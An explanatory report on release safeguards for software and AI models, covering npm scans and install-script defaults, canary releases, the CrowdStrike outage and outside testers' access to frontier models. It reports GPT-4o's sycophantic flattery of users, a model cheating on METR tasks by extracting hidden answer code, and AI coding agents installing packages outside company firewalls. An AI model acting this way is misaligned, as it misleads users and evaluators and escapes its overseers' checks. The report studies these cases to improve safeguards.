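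Debian is also much smaller than npm. More than 30,000 packages are published on npm each day, so a three-day queue would hold more than 90,000 at a time. The queue itself would need no staff, but someone would have to judge requests to skip it. If publishers asked to speed up just 1% of releases, for instance to fix a security hole, there would be more than 300 requests a day. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster reviews, which could pay for some of that work.

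GitHub has chosen a different kind of hold, called staged publishing, in which a package's own maintainers approve a release before it goes out. The feature is optional and became generally available on 22 May 2026. npm's documentation describes no minimum wait and no outside reviewer. npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 versions with one confirmation.

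Staged publishing might have stopped the Nx attack, because the attackers had a stolen publishing token but not a maintainer's approval. The Nx team adopted a similar approval step afterwards. Staged publishing would be less reliable against an attack like the one on axios, where the attacker controlled the lead maintainer's computer. An upload queue would have given the other axios maintainers days to object, and one of them noticed the attack within about 80 minutes.

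In June 2026 GitHub also began blocking high-impact npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. The wait gives the owner of a stolen account time to recover it before the thief can release anything.

Of all these measures, npm's pre-release scan, which GitHub announced on 28 July 2026, comes closest to a true gate.

| Measure | Delay | Who examines the version | Who has to set it up |
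|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | Usually days | Scanners, early installers and researchers, after release | Each user or tool |
| Upload queue | Days | Scanners, maintainers and volunteers, before release | The registry |
| Staged publishing | Until a maintainer approves | The package's own maintainers, if they choose to | Each package's maintainers |
| npm's scan | About 5 minutes, sometimes 15 or more | GitHub's software, with staff for some cases | The registry |

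OpenSourceMalware argues that GitHub has moved its existing scanner to an earlier point without making it better at detecting malware. The announcement doesn't say whether the scanner has changed. Even an unchanged scanner would do more good at that point, because the malware it detects would never reach users. With debug and axios, detection took minutes but removal took hours. Holding packages back until they pass the scan eliminates the wait for removal.

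The critique is more convincing about what a five-minute scan can't detect. According to the critique, the scan is likely to catch crude or familiar malware but miss attacks that begin with a harmless version and add the harmful part weeks later. GitHub also has to limit false alarms. It estimated in April that wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers a day. To reduce false alarms, it now asks the makers of legitimate security tools that resemble malware to declare what their packages do. Attackers have no reason to declare this honestly, so the extra work falls on honest developers.

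Malware has continued to get through. Databricks found that a wave of attacks in August 2026 compromised more than 100 legitimate packages. In November, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) described another harmful version published from a maintainer's stolen account. GitHub didn't say exactly when the scan would cover every package, so some of the August versions may not have gone through it. We also can't tell from these cases how often the scan fails without a count of what it blocked. A cooldown is still useful because it gives outside scanners and a package's maintainers days to find what a five-minute check missed.

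## Refusing unreviewed code by default

Once a package passes npm's scan or outlasts a cooldown, it can do whatever its author wrote it to do. A registry or a company can also let people publish as before but withhold some of a package's usual permissions until someone grants them, which reduces the damage that unexamined harmful code can do.

The idea is much older than npm. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses every request unless a rule allows it.

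The argument for refusing by default is that designers of a large system will overlook something. If they leave a legitimate user off a list of permissions, the mistake is safe and easy to detect, because that user complains and someone corrects the list. If they rely on a list of prohibitions instead, a dangerous request they overlooked will succeed, and perhaps nobody will notice. The drawback of refusing by default is that honest people are repeatedly refused.

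### Reviewing only the exceptions

A default-deny policy doesn't hold up releases the way a review gate does. Reviewers need to examine only the releases that request a permission withheld by default, such as running commands during installation.

Suppose a project uses *n* packages, each with *u* new versions a month, and a share *s* of them need the withheld power. Reviewing everything takes *n* × *u* reviews a month, and reviewing the exceptions takes

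*n* × *s* × *u*.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 packages each release one new version a month, and 2% of those versions need the power withheld from unreviewed code. Reviewers then check 20 versions a month instead of 1,000. The other 980 still run without review, so the review gap remains large. Whether users are much safer depends on how much attackers need that power.

Default-deny also usually leaves each project to decide on its own exceptions, whereas a registry that reviews versions before publishing them does so once for everybody. If 10,000 projects need the same package, 10,000 people may have to judge the same script, most of them with less expertise than a registry's staff.

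### What npm version 12 refuses

An install script is a command that runs automatically when someone installs a package. Package authors use these scripts to compile code for a particular computer or set up configuration. npm once defended running them by default, arguing that their usefulness outweighed the risk of worms. In 2021 it rejected a proposal to make them optional because it considered the change too disruptive.

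*Make install scripts opt-in* (JamieMagee, 2026) revived the proposal after the Shai-Hulud and axios attacks. By then, npm was the only major JavaScript package manager that still ran dependencies' install scripts by default. npm's developers accepted the proposal in June 2026, and version 12 became generally available on 8 July, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026).

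GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists three things that npm now refuses unless a project allows them.

| Refused by default | What it means | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts | Commands that a dependency runs during installation, including automatic compilation | Malware can run before anyone uses the package |
| Git sources | Packages that npm fetches straight from a code repository | A package's settings could replace the Git program itself and run code even with scripts turned off |
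| Remote addresses | Package archives from a web address outside the registry | Another route for running code during installation |

The last two rules also cover packages that other packages bring in. They make npm's new scan harder to avoid, because the scan covers only packages published to the registry. GitHub (2026) left the defaults for local files and folders unchanged, and a project's own scripts still run.

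By default, npm skips unapproved install scripts, completes the installation and lists the affected packages. A developer can then approve or deny each one. According to npm's manual, an approval normally covers only the installed version, so the package returns to the list when it is updated. The project stores these decisions in a settings file that the whole team shares. Teams can also choose a stricter mode in which an unapproved script makes the installation fail.

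Developers can instead approve a package by name, which covers every future version. This saves work but gives up much of the protection, since any version released by an attacker who hijacks the package is already approved. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of this kind of shortcut, in which a system remembers an earlier permission check instead of repeating it.

### What still runs

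Blocking install scripts does not stop malware that runs when an application uses the package. Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* demonstrates this with a few lines of code placed outside any function, which run as soon as an application loads the package. Attackers can therefore move their code from the install script to the package itself.

That move makes a worm spread more slowly. GitHub says attackers favour install scripts because the scripts can steal passwords at once, without waiting for someone to run the package. It is uncertain how much the wait slows a worm, because developers often install a package and run their tests within minutes, on the same machine.

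In the Databricks study, attackers added or changed install scripts in most hijacked versions but in few of the packages they created themselves. The new default should therefore disrupt most hijacks like these, at least until attackers adapt, but do little against packages that were malicious from the start.

### How many packages need an exception

In the discussion of JamieMagee's proposal, another developer called the packages that still rely on install scripts a "small but legitimate tail". Examples include canvas and sqlite3, which may have to compile code on the user's machine. Many other packages now supply ready-built programs for each type of computer instead. Bun, a rival to npm, blocks install scripts except those from about 400 packages that it trusts by default. Developers publish far more packages than that on npm in a single day, but thousands of projects may have to make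 an exception for a single popular package that needs its install script.

Neither figure measures how many projects broke when version 12 arrived. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, collected better data before introducing its own default refusal. In July 2026 it began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with a stolen publishing password could have added a harmful file to a version that users had trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says the registry's staff know of no such attack so far.

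PyPI's staff first checked how often honest maintainers did the same thing. In the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, they reported that 1,295 projects had added a file at least 14 days after a release in roughly the previous year. A one-day limit would have affected 2,478 projects, nearly twice as many. The staff expected the new error to affect two or three projects a day. In a narrower check, only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added files for the latest version of Python after the 14 days.

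Maintainers can get around the refusal by publishing a new version, so PyPI doesn't need anyone to judge exceptions. Scanners and cooldowns then correctly treat the added files as new. But the rule broke some useful work. One developer in the same discussion had been rehearsing releases every night on PyPI's test site by uploading to an existing version, and those uploads began to fail.

### Making sure that reviewed code is what runs

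PyPI's rule keeps an old release from changing after people have come to trust it. npm's approvals have a similar aim, but a developer in the discussion of the npm proposal pointed out that an approved script can download a program from a fixed web address. Whoever controls that address can replace the program at any time, while the package itself stays the same and passes every check.

The same developer had suggested approving the exact script file instead of the package version. JamieMagee replied that this would mean checking every program the script relies on and rechecking them after each update, and that people would start approving the prompts without reading them. The developer accepted that stricter approval would also not have solved the download problem.

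Chrome, like Apple's App Store, deals with this problem by forbidding the download. Under Manifest V3, an extension must carry its code inside the package that Google reviews. It may fetch data, such as a list of websites to block, but may not fetch code from elsewhere and run it. (Google makes a few exceptions, for example for tools that run scripts their users supply.)

The rule keeps a review valid for longer, but it does not make the review more thorough. An extension can contain a harmful function that stays inactive until a downloaded setting turns it on. A reviewer could find the function because it is in the package, but if the reviewer misses it, the rule gives no further protection.

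### Company-wide rules

Companies can apply default-deny to their employees' browsers. Chrome lets administrators block all extensions except those they approve. A company with thousands of employees might need to review only the few dozen extensions its staff request, instead of relying on Google's review of hundreds of thousands.

The allowlist identifies an extension but not a version, so one approval also covers later updates. If a company had approved AI Sidebar while it was harmless, the extension would have stayed on the list after an update made it harmful. Administrators can also block extensions that request particular permissions, which limits the damage from a bad update. But many useful extensions need the same permissions, so a strict rule would require many exceptions.

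For npm packages, GitHub (2026) introduced a firewall in October as a preview for its large business customers. It sits between a company's computers and the registry and checks each download against rules that the company sets. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) describes the available checks:

- whether the version has a public malware warning;
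- whether it has a known vulnerability, with only critical ones blocked unless the company chooses otherwise;
- whether it has recently gained an install script;
- whether it lacks a proof of origin that earlier versions had;
- whether it is too new, with a default minimum age of one day.

If the firewall blocks a package by mistake, an employee can ask an administrator or security manager for an exception.

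Most of these checks are the kind of prohibition Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. A malicious package with no public warning passes the malware check, as some of the MALFEX packages would have. The minimum age is closer to default-deny because it refuses every new version, harmless or not. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that enforces a seven-day wait with its own tool. The tool refused 71 downloads in twelve days, and all the ones Jurković checked were normal releases.

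The firewall also protects only the computers that use it, so someone has to configure each build server and AI coding agent to send its requests there. AI agents may install packages without anyone asking them to, and an agent that connects directly to npm avoids every check. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" requires a system to check every access, so a company would also need to block direct connections.

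### Approval by habit

Default-deny relies on someone actually deciding whether to allow each exception. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before gaining access, which gives them a chance to consider whether they need it. Developers who are trying to get a program to work may not stop to consider this.

The researcher Paul McCarty predicts that developers will approve blocked scripts blindly because a working build always matters more to them than a lower risk of malware (Poireault, 2026, *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*). Checkmarx and Noelle Murata, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, expect the same. npm makes blind approval easy with a single command that approves every pending script.

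None of the critics measured how often this happens, but their predictions fit the rise in silent approvals at the software company that doubled its output. The npm list also gives a hurried reviewer little information. It shows the command a package would run, but that command may only start another file, which the developer would have to open and read.

Even a careless approval leaves some protection if it covers only one version. When an attacker publishes a harmful update, npm blocks its install script until someone approves that version too, and by then others may have found the malware. A team loses this protection if it approves packages by name alone or has its build server approve everything automatically.

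McCarty also worries that developers of harmless packages may find odd ways to do without install scripts, and that these workarounds may look like malware. Scanners would then raise more false alarms, and real malware would be harder to spot. McCarty nevertheless considers the end of automatic install scripts the most important change npm could make, according to OpenSourceMalware. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, also supports the new defaults because they don't depend on every developer spotting every bad package. Evans expects attackers to turn next to companies' private package stores.

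### Proof of origin in the TanStack attack

A developer who has no time to read a script may approve it because it comes from a trusted project. A build attestation helps to check the source by providing a signed record of which code repository and automated process produced a file. If a thief steals a maintainer's password and uploads a package by hand, the package will lack the usual attestation. AutoDoc Security Notes argues that checking for attestations would have caught the axios attack, because the genuine versions had them and the harmful ones did not.

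Checking for valid attestations, the signed records of how a package was built, would not have caught the attack on TanStack, a project whose packages help programmers build websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* records. One of the packages had 12.7 million downloads a week. The attackers got their code into TanStack's own release process without stealing a publishing password, and that process then built and published the harmful versions with valid attestations. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm.

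The attestations were accurate, as Patch Day Alert points out, because TanStack's system had built those files. To conclude that the files were safe, a user would also have to assume that nothing harmful had entered the build. A person or a program has to examine the code to test that assumption, and an attestation can be valid when neither has done so. Attestations still help a reviewer rule out one kind of forgery and trace a file to its source.

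Outsiders discovered the attack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's monitoring had not raised an alarm, and the project admitted that discovery could have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. The attack still had time to do damage. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported that the attack reached it the same day, though investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

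The malware ran through install scripts, so npm version 12 would have blocked it by default. GitHub's firewall would have accepted the packages' attestations, but its rule that packages must be at least one day old would probably have kept them out. Staged publishing, which became generally available eleven days after the attack, might have stopped it before release, since a maintainer would have had to confirm 84 versions that nobody had planned.

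From around January 2027, GitHub plans to require a person's approval for releases made with long-lived passwords that bypass two-factor authentication. The rule would not cover the route used in the TanStack attack. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from the project's build system, and GitHub recommends this method as a replacement for the passwords. Adventures in Nodeland proposes that a second maintainer review every release of the most popular packages. That would add a real check if the second maintainer reads the code, but one who trusts the build system might approve the release without reading it.

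Trusted publishing had another weakness, which the security company Bloom Security reported to GitHub in June 2026. Until a project made its first release this way, npm identified its code repository by name rather than by its permanent ID. If the owner had renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish as the project. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitHub now cancels a new trusted-publishing arrangement if nobody completes a release through it within 48 hours.

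## Gradual release and withdrawal

Default-deny limits what an unexamined release can do. A developer can also release a new version gradually, giving it to a small share of users first and extending it to more if no harm appears. Programmers often call this a canary release, after the birds that miners once used to detect poisonous gas.

### How it works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, lists three requirements for a gradual release: a way to give the new version to only some users, a way to judge whether it is working, and a release process that acts on that judgement. Developers also need a way to withdraw a faulty version, usually by restoring the previous one. Otherwise, users have to put up with the fault until someone writes a fix.

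In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An increase that small is easy to miss in the overall figures, so engineers compare the new version's error rate with the old version's over the same period.

Google's Android store lets developers release app updates gradually. The developer chooses a percentage, Google picks that share of users at random, and the developer raises the percentage by hand. The Android Developers Blog (2018) gives the example of releasing an update to 1% of an app's million users, then 10%, then everyone. According to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, developers can't do this with an app's first release, when users know least about it. If a developer stops a rollout, people who already have the new version keep it.

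The navigation app company Waze estimates that gradual release can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

### How large the first group must be

Gradual release works only if the harm shows up in the developer's measure before the release widens. Suppose a new version harms one user in 10,000, and the developer first gives it to 1% of users. If the first group has *n* people and each has a chance *p* of being harmed, the expected number of victims is *n* × *p*, and the chance that there are none is

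(1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*np*).

| Total users | First group (1%) | Expected victims in the first group | Chance of no victims | Expected victims if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 500 million | 5 million | 500 | almost 0% | 50,000 |

With a million users, the developer has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no harm in the first group. The group would need about 30,000 people, or 3% of users, for a 95% chance of including at least one victim.

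One victim may not be enough to reveal a problem, though. Suppose one user in 1,000 complains each week whatever the version, and a new version harms one user in 10,000, who also complains. A first group of 10,000 would produce about ten complaints anyway, so an eleventh would not stand out. A group of five million would produce about 5,000, typically varying by about 70, so 500 more would be obvious. Gradual release therefore detects rare harms much better in very large services than in small ones.

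Gradual release also works only if the harm appears before everyone has the new version. Google advises testing only one new version at a time, because overlapping tests make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. A company that follows this advice and releases daily can't watch each version for a week, so frequent releases reduce the time for observation as well as for review.

### The update that skipped the stages

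CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon program monitors computers for attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program gradually, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Another kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, gave the program new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. But CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

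On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. The definition for this type of update listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier updates and tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never had to read it. The July update required a particular value. CrowdStrike's automated checker was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs, so it approved the update. Falcon then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

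Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows devices failed, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike had trusted the update because it passed the company's checker, a stress test in March had succeeded, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked. None of these had tested the 21st input, so they were weak evidence that the new update was safe.

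CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received the faulty version. Computers that had already crashed had to stay running long enough to download the replacement, and many crashed again first. Some recovered after several restarts. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended a wired connection so that the computer would get online sooner. On other computers, someone had to delete the file by hand, which could require a recovery key if the computer was encrypted.

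By 24 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update, and by 29 July it was at about 99%. These figures include machines that never crashed, so a larger share of the crashed ones may still have been down.

Gradual release would probably have prevented most of the damage, because the fault was obvious almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had stopped after 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even at 12 updates a day, the company could have watched each one for two hours before sending the next. CrowdStrike needs to send these updates quickly because attackers keep changing their methods, but a delay of an hour or two would have been a minor drawback.

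The company seems to have treated these updates as less risky because they contained configuration data rather than code. New code and new configurations trigger most of Google's incidents, which is evidence against treating configuration updates as safer.

CrowdStrike now releases this content to successively larger groups, monitors it after each step, and lets customers decide when and where to install it. It also corrected the number of inputs and added checks for similar mismatches. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that Falcon can now also detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to safe mode without human help. Gradual release alone doesn't give computers a way to recover, which even a small first group needs.

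### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

| Check before launch | What it covered |
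|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved |
| A trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use |

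None of the checks required before launch measured sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update. It launched because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

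The trial had the structure of a gradual release, but it used an unsuitable measure. People often like agreement and praise, so the sycophancy that made the model harmful could also improve its ratings. A larger trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident. A longer trial might have helped, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

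OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the signals that guided the model's training. It believes this probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI used ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether it was good enough to launch, they were a poor independent check.

OpenAI began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored the update for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days.

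ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had released the update to only 1% of them during its two days of monitoring, about five million people would have received it by Sunday. Fewer people would have complained, so the company might have taken longer to notice the problem.

OpenAI said it would make several changes to its launch process:

- problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good;
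- tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before launch;
- expert testers' impressions carry more weight;
- some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback;
- the company announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

These changes address the right problem, because OpenAI had a warning but no rule for acting on it. They still require someone to delay a popular update because of a tester's impression.

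Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not solve the whole problem either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update, and that the update made this much worse.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

OpenAI could replace its model for everyone because the model ran on servers under its control. Other publishers have much less control after release.

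| Product | What the publisher or store can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Remove it from the store and, in some cases, disable installed copies | Other installed copies, and any data the extension has stolen |
| Software package | Remove it from the registry | Downloaded copies, anything the package installed, and stolen passwords |
| Hosted AI model | Replace it on the company's servers | Answers it has already given and their effects |
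| AI model with published weights | Remove the official download | Every copy that someone has kept |

Whether an extension keeps running after a store removes it depends largely on why it was removed. Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page* explains that Chrome disables malware, but if an extension broke another rule or its developer withdrew it, Chrome only warns users and lets them keep it. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* reports that the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores had removed 17 malicious extensions with over 840,000 downloads, but users still had to uninstall them by hand.

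An honest developer who releases a faulty extension can fix it more quickly by restoring the previous version. Google's *Rollback a published Chrome Web Store item* says the old version can be back in the store within a minute, without another review. Browsers then install it through their normal updates. Users may lose data if the faulty version changed how the extension stores it.

Packages are harder to withdraw because other servers keep copies. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) reports that some mirrors of PyPI, the Python registry, do not copy its deletions. The study examined download records for 861 malicious files and found that 72% were still being downloaded long after their discovery. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found a similar problem with packages for the Go programming language. At least 1,577 malicious items had entered a separate download service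 before their source disappeared from GitHub, and many remained available from that service long afterwards.

Deleting every copy of a malicious package might not repair the damage. GitHub's *Malicious Package in bitcoin-sweep* (2020) advises anyone who installed that package to treat the whole computer as compromised and to replace all passwords and keys stored on it, using another machine. GitHub warns that removing the package may leave other malicious software behind.

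Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's servers. The developer can release a safer version but can't make people switch. Warning people about a malicious package helps because they normally want to remove it, but someone who keeps a dangerous model may want it for the abilities that led the developer to withdraw it.

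### When fast withdrawal is enough

Fast withdrawal can replace prior review if harm shows up quickly, the publisher can reach every affected copy, and the damage in the meantime is small or repairable. A website with a misplaced button meets all three conditions. The CrowdStrike update met only the first. OpenAI could reach every user but did not recognise the harm in time. The Nx attack on npm lasted about four hours, and the thieves still had the stolen passwords after npm removed the packages.

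The seriousness of the harm matters as much as the number of victims. In the earlier example with 500 million users, a gradual release that stops at 1% still harms about 500 people. The company can refund them if the fault charges them twice for a subscription, but no refund or rollback is enough if it causes fatal medical errors. In that case, the company should have looked for the fault before release.

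Gradual release is also much better at catching mistakes than attacks. A malicious developer has no reason to start with a small group or to stop when users complain. A store could impose the stages itself, but an attacker could wait them out, as with a cooldown.

Releasing to a small group first also gives little protection if one person can do enormous damage, for example by using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Companies can reduce this risk by choosing the users, as they do in limited previews of AI models, but they have to choose well. OpenAI says that before launch it tests extensively for the severe dangers it knows about, and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems, such as changes in tone. Sycophancy is difficult to place in either category because it can look like a change in tone but be dangerous for a user in a mental health crisis.

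## How long outside testers get with frontier models

AI developers look for the most severe dangers before releasing a model, and they give some research organisations and government institutes early access to help. They usually summarise the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks that they publish around release.

### What a test involves

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's current flagship model. SecureBio, which studies how AI could help people misuse biology, asked the model difficult questions about laboratory work. It also gave the model longer tasks, such as rebuilding published AI tools for biologists and evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. It counted how often the model refused dangerous requests, and its virologists questioned the model by hand.

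A set of tasks that was hard enough for one model may be too easy for the next, so testers may have to build new ones. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find the upper limit of its abilities quickly. The model solved some that had been too hard for every public model METR had tested, and METR couldn't establish a limit without developing more hard tasks. Some tasks are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

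Poor instructions or tools can make a capable model look weak, so testers need time to draw out its full ability. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide and a version of the model without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). Testers who have only the safeguarded version can't always tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

Testers then run each task many times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. Rare behaviour takes far more runs to detect. By the formula given earlier for gradual release, testers need about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs with probability *p* in each run. Anthropic reports that some unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 runs.

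If outside testers were limited to 1,000 runs of a model a day, three days would be enough to reliably detect behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and 20 days would be enough for behaviour that occurs once in about 6,700. Raising the limit to 10,000 runs a day would help them more than the extra 17 days.

Testers also have to read transcripts of what the model did. METR often reports a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, such as by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR put its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A tester who hadn't noticed the cheating would have reported the highest one.

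Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers may have to repeat their work. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate filtering software turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the DNA checks, whereas earlier test versions had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio received the launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

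### Documented access times

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects access times from system cards and testers' reports. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The table below uses these entries up to GPT-5.5. A copy of METR's own account, kept by the Longterm Wiki, supports the one for GPT-4.5.

The later entries come from the testers themselves. METR had ten business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The last column converts each period to weekdays, ignoring public holidays. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.

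| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | about 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | about 50 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
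| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
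| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 26 October to 13 November | 15 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is missing because its documented dates do not show how long outside testers had access. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR (2026) dates its observations on an early version to 23 September, 47 days before the release on 9 November.

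Apollo Research, another outside tester, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to provide a formal assessment. That decision doesn't mean that Apollo found the model either dangerous or safe.

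Access times have both risen and fallen since 2024. Of the models in the table, METR had about a week with each of the three earliest it tested, and two to three weeks with most later ones. SecureBio had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. According to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI then had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although US organisations did. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2 again includes testing by AISI.

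### What the times leave out

The table covers only cases where someone disclosed how long testers had access. Companies may prefer to publish long periods, while testers have reason to mention short ones, so it is hard to say whether testers had more or less time in the undisclosed cases.

The time a team has access to a model can also differ from the time it spends on the evaluation. A team may spend the first two days of access getting its tools to run, and it may be testing another company's model in the same week. It can also build tasks before its access begins and analyse results after it ends. METR could run Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but it may have spent longer on the evaluation.

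Many testers saw an early version of the model. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 concern a version that Anthropic had almost seven more weeks to change. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards and that outside testing it had commissioned confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. SecureBio could not settle the question either, because its eight days of access were to an earlier version.

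### The European figure of 20 business days

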